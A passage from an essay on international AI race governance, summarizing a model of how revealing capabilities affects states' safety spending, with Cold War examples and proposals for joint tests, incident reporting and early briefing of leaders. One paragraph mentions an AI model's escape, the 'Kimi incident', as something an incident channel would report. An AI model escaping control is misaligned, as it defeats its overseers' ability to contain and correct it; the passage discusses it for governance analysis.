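Joint tests and incident reports also reveal how capable a rival is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what this does to a race in which states sacrifice some performance for safety. Each state has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety. The chance that a state wins is

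1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 65 percent chance if m is 6. The winner then deploys the technology, which works safely with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster for both.

Revealing capabilities can make states more or less careful, depending on how far apart they are. States that find a wide gap have less reason to cut corners on safety, because the leader can win safely and the other state has little hope of catching up. If they find they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. When even the smallest lead guarantees victory, the leader's level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader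 ahead by 0.45 runs a 50 percent risk of disaster, and a leader ahead by only 0.09 runs a 90 percent risk.

When a state knows only its own capability, it can't react to how close its rival is. A highly capable state assumes that it is probably ahead and spends more on safety, so the danger comes mainly from races between two weak states. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is usually safer than secrecy, but becomes more dangerous when small leads are very decisive. In their main illustration, this happens when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, is above about 6.

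Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples of both effects from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. More openness would have helped in that case. But when the Soviet Union did show its capability, by launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose cases that fit it.

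Governments that expect the winner of a race to superintelligence to dominate everyone else might well see even a small lead as decisive. For them, a joint test that showed the two sides to be nearly level could do more harm than good. The incident channel carries a similar danger, because an AI's escape shows how skilled it is. Bessent said that China had learned from the Kimi incident how powerful the technology was, and a government could take that as a reason to build more of it.

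An outside examiner could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a model's safeguards held and keeping its other test scores private. States that are still honoring an agreement also have less to fear from openness if it shows that neither is close to a superintelligence.

### Reaching leaders before they decide

A state that is planning to cheat can avoid nearly all of these checks. It will not send a secret model to foreign examiners or report the model's escape through the incident channel. Its own assessors will have to come from the few people who know about the project, most of whom will probably be there because they think it is safe enough. If Tierney is right that people feel more in control once they have settled on a course of action, the state's leaders will also become harder to persuade after they approve the project.

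Leaders would therefore have to learn about the danger while they have no secret project to defend. Tests of commercial AI can help, although they cover weaker systems than the one a secret project would build. Leaders could also write down in advance how much risk they would accept and how large they think the risk is. Engineers who later proposed a project and promised a much lower risk would have to explain what had changed.

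Negotiations over an agreement may be the best time to narrow the gap, because leaders are then likely to hear from foreign scientists as well as their own. A leader who takes office a few years later may hear only from the people who want to run the state's AI project.
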